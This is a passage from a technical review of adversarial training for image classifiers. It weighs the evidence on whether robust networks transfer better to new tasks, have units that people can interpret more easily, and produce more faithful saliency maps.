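Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S. Adversarial training lowers λ₁, which reduces the information about the image that the classifier effectively uses. Training with random noise lowers the average eigenvalue instead, so a few very sensitive directions can remain. This is consistent with Utrera and colleagues' finding that noise training improved transfer, but less than adversarial training did.

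Terzi and colleagues point out that people can approximately reconstruct an image from its robust representation, so the representation must still contain details that don't matter for the original labels, even if the original classifier doesn't use them. A new linear classifier may be able to use these details, which could explain why using less information on the original task helps with a new one. On this account, standard features fit the original task more closely, so they should be better for similar tasks and worse for distant ones.

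They tested the prediction by training a linear classifier and the preceding normalisation layer on ResNet-50 features. The robust networks had a perturbation budget of 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-100.

| Original task | New task | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) | 76.90 | 50.46 |
| ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03 | 93.91 |
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 63.06 | 72.84 |
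| ImageNet | Cars | 40.47 | 50.12 |
| ImageNet | Dogs | 66.25 | 88.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.61 | 55.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 94.96 | 79.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47 | 80.18 |

The robust networks did better than standard networks on the distant tasks and worse on the similar ones. The worse results on sharp photographs do not contradict Salman and colleagues' main results, because they chose the perturbation budget ε separately for each dataset, and their own ResNet-50 with ε = 3 also did worse than the standard network on Cars.

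The ImageNet results are weak evidence for the distance theory. House numbers and digits are unlike ImageNet photographs, but the images are also tiny, so resolution could explain the robust network's lead. The Dogs dataset consists of images taken from ImageNet, which favors the network that classifies ImageNet better.

The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence because the images in all these datasets are about the same size. Robustness still helped with house numbers and hurt with CIFAR-10, so resolution can't fully explain the difference. Distance can't easily explain it all either, because shrinking the Pets photographs left the breeds unchanged but turned an 8-point loss for the robust network into a 15-point gain. The blurred photographs may also be visually further from ImageNet, which would make the effects of distance and lost detail hard to separate.

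The gap between robust and standard networks nearly disappears when more of the network is retrained, whichever network was ahead. Starting from CIFAR-100, the robust ResNet-50 led by 15.0 points on SVHN when Terzi and colleagues trained only the classifier and the layer before it. Its lead fell to 0.2 points when they also updated the normalisation layers throughout the network, and to 0.03 when they updated everything. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's lead shrank from 5.7 points to 0.4. This is what one would expect if a network can easily relearn the missing features, since the theory concerns what a linear classifier can extract from a frozen representation.

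### Does adversarial training filter out weak signals?

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, proved that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simplified setting. They assume T original tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input for task t is

$$x = y\,B a_t + \text{noise}$$

The matrix B spans a small subspace that all the tasks share, including the new one, and aₜ gives the direction and strength of the signal for task t. A good representation recovers this subspace. The learner finds the best linear classifier β of length at most 1 for each original task, then extracts the shared subspace from all these classifiers together.

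The effect of an ℓ2 attack on one task follows from a short calculation. The worst perturbation points directly against the classifier, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}-y\,\beta^\top(x+\delta)=-y\,\beta^\top x+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$$

The average of yx over the training data, m, estimates the signal Baₜ. If m is longer than ε, the best β has length 1 and points along m, exactly as in standard training. If m is shorter than ε, the penalty outweighs any benefit and the best β is zero, so adversarial training drops only the tasks with weak signals.

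Suppose some tasks have signals of length 1 and others have signals of length 10, with equal noise. The directions estimated from the strong tasks are about ten times more precise. Standard training gives all the estimates equal length, so poor ones count as much as good ones. Adversarial training with ε = 5 keeps only the good ones. This makes the classifiers for the weak tasks useless, but it estimates the shared subspace more accurately. A network could therefore get worse at its original task and better at transfer.

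For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values in β. This sets many small entries of β to zero, which helps if only a few input values matter. The main error term in the theory then depends on √(s²/nT) instead of √(p/nT), where n is the number of examples per task, p the number of input values and s the approximate number that matter. With p = 150,528 and s = 20, that term is about 19 times smaller, although a logarithmic factor cancels much of this gain.

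These results need strong assumptions. For ℓ2 attacks, the tasks must fall into weak and strong groups, the attack budget must lie between the two groups' strengths, and the strong tasks must cover the whole shared subspace. For ℓ∞ attacks, the signal must be sparse. Deng and colleagues show that standard training is already close to optimal when the data lack such structure. They also compare the two methods using upper bounds on the error, which may differ from the actual errors. In the ℓ2 case, a standard method that gave more weight to stronger tasks might achieve a similar improvement.

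The theory does not explain why the best budget in Salman and colleagues' experiments changed with the new dataset and the resolution of its images, even though all their networks learned from ImageNet. In the theory's ℓ2 case, the right budget depends on the strengths of the original tasks. A fuller theory would have to include the size of the details that the new task requires. The single-pixel example does this crudely, and for now it accounts for the results better than either formal theory.

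### Accuracy on a new task is different from robustness on it

So far, "better transfer" has meant higher accuracy on unaltered images, but a network's robustness may also transfer. With a frozen representation, some of it should carry over, since a linear classifier depends on the image only through features that small perturbations barely change. Terzi and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the new classifier's output can't be more sensitive to the image than the representation is. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that, among ResNets pre-trained with and without labels, those more vulnerable to attacks on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable after fixed-feature transfer.

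Retraining the whole network can destroy this protection. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested robustness to 15 ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than to adversarial attacks. They measured the average share of the clean-image score lost on corrupted images. Two methods of training on altered images made ResNet-50s more robust to corruption on ImageNet, but after full-network transfer to CIFAR-10, neither network was more robust than a standard ResNet-50. In detection and segmentation, both kept some of their advantage, but an ordinary Swin transformer of similar size did better than either.

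Yamada and Otani also retrained four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 5, for object detection on COCO and for segmentation on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes. The network with ε = 0.1 had the smallest relative drop of the four on ImageNet but the largest on the new tasks. They concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer.

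That conclusion is stronger than the results allow, because larger budgets went with smaller relative drops on the new tasks. But larger budgets also went with lower scores on clean images, and a relative drop can make a poor model look good. A model that falls from 30 to 21 drops 30%, and one that falls from 40 to 26 drops 35%, but the second scores higher on both clean and corrupted images. The experiment does show that the ranking of networks by corruption robustness on ImageNet can reverse after transfer.

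Theoretical work suggests that robustness can sometimes transfer without retraining. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. After adversarial pre-training, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks from the same family, even though the examples are unaltered. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs can still suffer however much data it has, so in this setting at least, better robustness on a new task does not bring better accuracy.

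### Larger and newer networks

Nearly all the evidence that robust networks transfer more accurately comes from convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet or CIFAR. Many engineers now start from vision transformers or CLIP encoders trained on far larger image collections. Robust versions of these models may or may not transfer more accurately than standard ones, and a limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison of the two across a range of new tasks.

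The closest result for CLIP is discouraging but indirect. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) used one CLIP model to teach another. When the teacher had first been adversarially trained on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, the student became more accurate on TinyImageNet but much less accurate on several other datasets. The paper attributes this to overfitting. Adversarial training on a small dataset late in a model's training may have quite different effects from adversarial training on a huge dataset from the start.

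Deng and colleagues provide a little evidence about how the advantage changes with the size of the training set. They trained ResNet-18s on a tenth of ImageNet, then added the remaining images with labels predicted by another network. Adversarial training with ε = 1 raised transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8% with the small set and from 78.8% to 87.8% with the large one. The advantage hardly shrank, from 9.8 to 9.0 points, as the training set grew tenfold. But the larger set was only the size of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 has tiny images, for which the advantage of robust networks is greatest.

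## Are the individual neurons of robust networks easier for people to understand?

The second claimed benefit of adversarial training is that it makes a network's individual units (neurons or convolutional channels) easier for people to understand. Transfer experiments don't test this, because they measure how useful the whole representation is. If robust networks use the features that people use, a person should be able to examine one unit and work out what activates it. In the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50, for example, a person should be able to give names such as "fur" to many of the 2,048 entries of R(x).

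### Drawing what a unit responds to

Researchers can search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most strongly, or they can construct such an image. The second method is called feature visualisation. It starts from an image x₀, often random noise, and uses gradient ascent to change the pixels so that the activation of unit i rises:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

In a standard network, the result usually looks like the starting image or like an abstract pattern, even though the unit's activation is very high. The cause is the same as for adversarial examples. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the image. If every input value moves by a tiny amount a in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about

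$$a\sum_j |g_j|$$

With 150,528 values, this sum can be large even when each change is too small to see. Gradient ascent can therefore activate the unit strongly without producing anything a person would recognise.

The usual remedy is to regularise the search by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, smoothing the gradients, or searching only among images that look natural. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the regularisation. They add that even regularised pictures of units in the penultimate layer of standard networks rarely show anything recognisable. The researchers who refined the technique on GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network, had already remarked that its units in that layer did not seem to represent meaningful ideas.

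Engstrom and colleagues used gradient ascent without regularisation to generate images that strongly activated individual units in a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They trained both networks on the nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet, the robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The robust network's images showed recognisable things, and the images for a given unit showed the same thing even when the ascent began from different starting images. One unit's images showed long fish, and another's showed insect legs. The test photographs that activated these two units most strongly showed the same features, so the features were not just artefacts of gradient ascent. Networks trained on the full ImageNet gave similar results.

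This result is more surprising because the changes to the images could be so large. The procedure took 200 steps of length 1, so it could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 200, while adversarial training used perturbations of at most 3. Training against tiny changes apparently also affects how units respond to very large ones. Adversarial training does not act on units directly, but it penalises faint patterns that greatly change the class scores. A unit with a large weight in the last layer can't respond strongly to such patterns without changing those scores, which probably explains part of the effect.

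However, Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. They did not ask other people to name the features, and did not count how many of the 2,048 units had a recognisable one. Fish and insects are also two of the nine classes, so the features of units for long fish and insect legs may be closely related to the labels. Stopping the ascent early adds a unit's feature to a photograph while keeping the rest of the image, which is a simple form of concept editing.

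### Recovering an image from its representation

Representation inversion applies the same idea to all the units at once. It starts from a source image x₁ and changes it until its representation matches that of a target image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

In a standard network, the result still looks like x₁. In the robust network, the image looked broadly like the target after 10,000 steps of gradient descent. This worked from different source images and from random noise. It also worked when the targets were kaleidoscope patterns or photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine in the training set. Engstrom and colleagues also mixed the representations of two photographs and inverted the mixture, which produced a plausible intermediate image, whereas averaging the pixels gives two faint, overlapping images.

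They also measured how far the source image had to move for its representation to match the target's. They limited δ to a given ℓ2 length, from 2 to 512, and recorded the smallest distance they found between the two representations, divided by the length of the target's representation. For the standard network, the distance fell close to zero while the image had barely changed. For the robust network, it stayed high until the limit was many times larger than the training budget of 3. If adversarial training had only protected a small region around each image, the distance should have dropped soon after the limit passed 3.

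The curve shows that a small pixel change to a source image can't bring its robust representation close to a target's unless the two representations were already similar. It does not show that the representation records concepts. A colour thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels holds 2,028 numbers, about as many as R(x). Each number is an average over many pixel values, so small perturbations hardly change it, and matching another image's thumbnail requires a large change. Inverting a thumbnail would produce a blurry likeness of any target, including a kaleidoscope pattern. The inversion results therefore fit a representation that stores the coarse look of an image about as well as one that stores human concepts. The visualisations of single units are better evidence of concepts, because maximising one entry of a thumbnail would give a coloured patch and not an insect's legs.

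### Matching units to labelled concepts

Other researchers had already tried to quantify the meaning of units. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, argued that units in standard networks only appear to detect objects. They made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compared the real and adversarial images that activated each unit most. One unit in VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads in real photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds.

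They scored each unit by how closely related its favourite images were. Let pⱼ be the share of those images that belong to class j, and let d be the number of links between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. The score is

$$\sum_{j,k} p_j\,p_k\,e^{-d(j,k)^2/2}$$

A unit scores 1 if the images that activate it most all come from one class. If they are split evenly between two classes, the score is 0.57 for classes two links apart, such as two kinds of cat, and 0.50 for classes four links apart, such as a cat and a dog. A unit that responds equally to 100 unrelated classes scores 0.01. Five volunteers compared pairs of units and chose the one that more consistently represented a high-level concept. Their choices agreed with the score 84 to 89% of the time.

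Dong and colleagues then retrained three networks with a loss that differs from ordinary adversarial training. With x* for the adversarial version of x, and φ for the activations of the last convolutional layer, they minimised

$$\tfrac12 L(x,y)+\tfrac12 L(x^*,y)+0.1\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert_2^2$$

The last term directly rewards the network for giving an image and its adversarial version similar activations. After training, the real and adversarial images that most activated a unit did show similar things. Since the network was trained to do roughly this, the result is weak evidence about whether the units had become more meaningful to people.

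A shorter paper with the same title by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) provides a better test. It used a similar loss with a one-step attack, then counted the units that matched a concept in Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A unit matches a concept when the area where it is active overlaps well with the labelled area. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of matching units, first in the standard network and then in the adversarially trained one.

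| Network | Objects, real images | Textures, real images | Objects, adversarial images | Textures, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 / 16.4 | 13.3 / 20.7 | 10.2 / 11.3 | 12.1 / 18.8 |
| VGG-16 | 34.6 / 30.9 | 11.9 / 18.0 | 6.4 / 17.4 | 2.9 / 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 / 33.8 | 12.7 / 21.3 | 6.1 / 6.8 | 4.3 / 15.0 |

On real images, adversarial training did not increase the share of units that matched objects in any of the three networks. The total share of matching units rose by 3.5 percentage points in AlexNet, 2.2 in VGG-16 and 12.3 in ResNet-18, but most or all of the increase came from units that matched textures. Dong and colleagues measured the consistency of the units with nearly the same WordNet score, and it fell very slightly on real images, from 0.0261 to 0.0251 in ResNet-18.

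On adversarial images, the retrained networks had more matching units for both objects and textures, most clearly in VGG-16. But units in a network that resists attacks should change less under attack, so this increase is largely the same robustness measured at the level of units. These results count against the idea that adversarial training turns units into object detectors. They are limited evidence about robust networks in general, because the attack was weak and the loss included the extra term.

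### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood individual units by using a task with correct answers instead of judgement by eye. They compared nine networks trained for or adapted to ImageNet, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, and chose 84 units at random from each. In every trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs better matched the strongly activating set, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

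The 18 reference images were either natural photographs from ImageNet or synthetic feature visualisations. The two new images were always natural photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation, which made the task as easy as possible. For each network and each kind of reference image, 63 crowd workers completed 40 trials, so 30 people judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses and analysed the 76,000 that passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

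With synthetic images, people scored substantially and significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also scored significantly higher on it than on every other network in this part of the study except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make visualisations for them.

With natural photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Natural photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images for every network tested with both, including the robust one. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the differences they examined in size, data, architecture or training had made individual units easier to interpret.

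Zimmermann and colleagues regularised the visualisations in this test by adding a term that rewards variety among the images for a unit. They tuned the term separately for each unit, while requiring the images to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. The robust network kept its advantage when the standard network's visualisations were regularised too, so the advantage isn't confined to the plain gradient ascent that Engstrom and colleagues used. This makes the test the strongest evidence that robustness improves feature visualisation.

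### Easier to draw or easier to understand?

The robust network had a clear lead only when people predicted units' responses from synthetic images. If adversarial training gave units clearer meanings, people should also have predicted their responses better from photographs. The result suggests that adversarial training mainly makes units easier to illustrate with synthetic images, and the units themselves may be no simpler than those in a standard network. Gradient ascent on a robust network is less likely to produce adversarial patterns, so the synthetic image resembles the photographs that activate the unit.

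The test with photographs could have missed a real difference, though. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the photographs that most activate a unit for feathers would probably show whole birds, which makes it hard to tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A participant could still choose the right photograph by matching birds with birds, so a unit with a precise meaning might get the same score as a unit with a vague one. The study was also designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

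Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by using new photographs that activated the unit slightly less strongly, from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned what the unit's most extreme images looked like, but little about how it behaved otherwise. The experiment covered only a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on image captions, so it is still unknown whether people understand the ordinary behaviour of robust units any better.

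The choice of layers may matter too. Engstrom and colleagues visualised units in the penultimate layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from layers throughout the network. If robustness mainly makes features in the last layers more meaningful, an average over all layers would hide most of the benefit. Both approaches also assume that single units are the right things to examine, which may be wrong if superposition spreads features over many units.

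Lower accuracy might also explain the robust network's advantage with synthetic images. Across the networks studied, scores with synthetic images tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, and the robust ResNet-50 is much less accurate than the standard one. A less accurate network may have simpler features that are easier to draw. But the trend is based on only seven networks, including the robust one, so the effects of robustness and low accuracy can't be separated. A fairer comparison would use a standard network with the same accuracy as the robust one.

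When participants saw natural photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this was true for two networks at most. People's feeling that they understand a visualisation is therefore a poor guide to whether they can use it to predict anything, which also bears on the earlier judgements by eye.

### Scoring units without people

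Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and E⁺ and E⁻ the matching sets of reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

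$$\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. The probability is high when each photograph looks more like its own set than the other set. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks.

The automated scores agreed well with the human ones. The correlation was 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for single units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human scores. The researchers also used the method to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks. In a new experiment, 236 people did much better on the easy units than on the hard ones.

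They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural photographs as references. The network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). The 835 included the robust ResNet-50 from the 2023 study, which apparently ranked below the standard ResNet-50. The paper does not discuss this comparison, and one robust network is too few to support a general conclusion. Still, the result agrees with the human test that used photographs, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if low accuracy or robustness generally made units clearer.

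A unit may also score highly because it detects something simple. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, the average score of its units peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network's accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The same concern applies to Dong and colleagues' counts, since most of the units that adversarial training added to them matched textures.

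### Using robust units to find spurious features

Robust units can be useful even if they are no easier to understand from photographs. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used them to find spurious features, such as the fingers that often appear in photographs labelled "band aid". They worked with a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3, and looked for the units that contributed most to each class. If wᵢⱼ is the last-layer weight that connects unit j to class i, the average contribution of unit j is

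$$w_{ij}\,\overline{R_j}$$

with the bar denoting the average over training images that the network assigns to class i. They kept the five units with the largest contributions to each class.

Five crowd workers then examined each unit. They saw the class's five most activating photographs, heatmaps of where the unit was active, and versions altered by gradient ascent to activate it more. The altered images helped where the heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and gradient ascent amplified the wires. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined whether the feature was "core" or spurious.

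Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit. The workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs among 5,000, with at least one in 357 classes.

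The spurious features came from the units most important to a robust network's predictions, so a feature can be robust and easy to recognise without being part of the object.

The workers had seen only five photographs per unit, so Singla and Feizi checked whether their labels applied more widely. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. They showed workers the top five and bottom five with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 features (95%). In the larger set, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that 96% of core features but only 87% of spurious ones passed a similar check. These rates are high, but all the images for a feature came from one class, so a unit that responds to water in photographs of ducks might respond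 to something else in photographs of trucks.

Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to test standard networks. They added random noise to the regions that a robust unit had marked and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. Without noise, the network classified 95.4% of drake (male duck) images correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. The robust units had therefore found cues that a more accurate standard network also relied on.

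The method can't easily find cues that have no particular place in the image, and it will miss others because it examines only five units per class. Singla and Feizi chose a robust network because earlier work had found its units easier to visualise, but their main experiments did not repeat the procedure with a standard network. Running the same worker study on both would show how much of the method's success depends on adversarial training rather than on showing people good photographs and heatmaps.

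## Are feature attributions from robust models more faithful, or only cleaner to look at?

The third claimed benefit of adversarial training concerns attributions, which score each part of an image for how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest attribution is the input gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for the class it predicts, the attribution of input value j is

$$a_j(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

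Researchers usually display these values as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. A standard network's map tends to look like noise, with little relation to the image. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that robust networks' maps showed structures from the image without any extra processing.

### Visual quality and fidelity

An attribution map can look clean without being faithful. Attribution fidelity is how far the prediction depends on the pixels that an attribution ranks highest. If a network recognises a duck partly by the water around it, a faithful map highlights the water, although most people would prefer a map that shows only the bird.

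Some methods produce attractive maps that hardly depend on the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite earlier tests of guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient. Its maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights or the training labels. Plain input gradients passed those tests, but in another earlier test they identified important pixels no better than a random ranking did. Stability doesn't guarantee fidelity either, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

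Fidelity has no single agreed measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including how far the prediction falls without the top-ranked features, how well it is preserved with only those features, and whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Attributions from a robust network could therefore score well on one measure and badly on another.

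### Why a robust gradient resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the appearance of robust maps with a linear classifier. It computes the score ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of the input values weighted by z, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The shortest perturbation that changes the class points straight along z, and its length is

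$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\angle(x,z)|$$

For a linear classifier with weights z, the gradient of the score is z, so the distance to the decision boundary equals the alignment between the image and its gradient. For an image with two pixel values, x = (3, 4), the distance is 3 when z = (1, 0) and 5, the largest possible for that image, when z = (3, 4). A linear classifier can therefore be very robust only if its weights look like the images it classifies.

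This explains why robust maps look better, but it gives no reason to think they are more faithful. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image and describes the classifier completely, whether or not it resembles the image. Making the classifier more robust makes its gradient look better but no more accurate as a description of the classifier.

In deep networks, the link between robustness and alignment is looser. Consider the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, and let g be the gradient of that difference. In a network built from the usual piecewise linear layers, the difference equals ⟨x, g⟩ + β, where β collects the contributions of the network's bias terms. The estimated distance to the boundary then satisfies

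$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\lVert g\rVert}+\frac{|\beta|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A network with a large β can be robust without its gradient resembling the image. Saliency maps also usually show the gradient of one class score rather than the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and these gradients can point in different directions.

Etmann and colleagues tested the link on networks made robust by penalising large gradients of the loss, not by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single ImageNet network, however, images with more robust predictions did not have visibly better aligned gradients. The alignment term's share of the bound above grew from less than 0.55 to almost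 0.85 as the ImageNet networks became more robust, which suggests they were becoming more like linear classifiers.

### Keeping only the highest-ranked pixels

Shah and colleagues tested fidelity more directly by asking whether pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They used a measure called DiffROAR, which builds on an earlier method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR).

1. Train a standard or robust network on the original images and compute the input gradient for each image.
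2. Make a copy of the dataset that keeps only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and set the others to zero. Make a second copy that keeps only the k% with the smallest gradients.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Measure the accuracy of each new network on test images masked in the same way, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

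A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Retraining is needed because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels blanked out, and might fail on them just because they are unfamiliar.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. The standard networks scored below zero when k was less than about 40%, so their gradients ranked pixels worse than chance. The robust networks scored above zero, and their scores rose with the perturbation budget.

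Standard gradients did not always fail. In simple fully connected networks, they scored above zero on house numbers (SVHN) and about the same as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Robust gradients did better on both, by roughly 10 to 30 points on SVHN when k was 10%. The table gives approximate scores for three other convolutional architectures when k was 20%, with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 for the robust versions.

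| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | −5 | 15 |
| Inception-v3 | 2 | 15 |
| VGG-11 | 1 | 15 |

The pattern also held when the learning rate and other training settings changed, and on CIFAR-10 it held whether the masked pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise.

### Does the test measure the network or the data?

The new networks in step 3 are separate from the network whose gradients are being judged. If a new network is accurate, the remaining pixels must contain information about the label, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original one. They also point out that the test can't work when the pixels are redundant. If every pixel alone reveals the class, all rankings score zero, even if the original network used only one pixel.

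The assumption is especially doubtful for robust networks. Adversarially trained networks use different features from standard ones, and Shah and colleagues apparently trained the new networks in the standard way. A robust network's ranking may therefore score well because it identifies pixels useful to a standard network.

Shah and colleagues also ran the test without retraining, giving the masked images to the original networks. Gradients from standard ResNets again ranked pixels badly and those from robust ResNets ranked them well, so the ResNet result does not depend on retraining. For fully connected networks, though, standard gradients now passed the test too.

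Without retraining, the network may change its answer only because the edited image is unlike any it has seen, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) describe a network that tells cows from camels. Painting over the sky might change its answer even if the sky was irrelevant to the original prediction. They prove, under idealised conditions, that attributions based on erasing pixels can recover the informative parts of an image only if erasing the uninformative parts does not affect the network's output.

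To withstand erasure, a network has to tolerate very large changes to the irrelevant pixels, whereas adversarial training prepares it for tiny changes to all pixels. Adversarial training might still help, but it isn't guaranteed to. Bhalla and colleagues instead fine-tune a network specifically to withstand erasure, alternating between finding the pixels it needs and training it to tolerate the removal of the others.

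### Images with a known answer

An attribution is easier to judge when researchers know which pixels the network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, whose images consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

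Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The gradients showed the same difference with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

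Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage. They proposed that the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit, consistent with this hypothesis. They also ruled out that the extra highlights were left over from the network's random starting weights, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

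Shah and colleagues also tried five other, more elaborate attribution methods on the standard networks, including one that covers parts of the image in turn, and all of them highlighted the irrelevant patch. On the robust networks, the methods highlighted only the digit, except for layer-wise relevance propagation on a ResNet-18.

BlockMNIST is the best evidence that adversarial training can improve fidelity, because it shows what the tested network relied on without retraining it. Its main weakness is that it is simpler than photographs, where useful features can appear almost anywhere and nobody knows in advance which ones a network uses.

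The standard network has learned that digits can appear in either block, so its score may be sensitive to digit-like marks in the block that currently holds the patch. The leaked gradients correctly measure this sensitivity. They mislead only people who read them as a map of what the network found in this image.

### A worked example with ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues reduced BlockMNIST to a problem small enough to work through by hand. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The last five never carry any information. Suppose that y = +1 and the third coordinate carries the signal:

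$$x=(0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$$

A faithful attribution should highlight only the third coordinate.

The standard solution is, in effect, to add up the first five coordinates:

$$S(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

The sign of S always gives the right label, but the gradient is the same for all five coordinates, including the four that are empty in this input.

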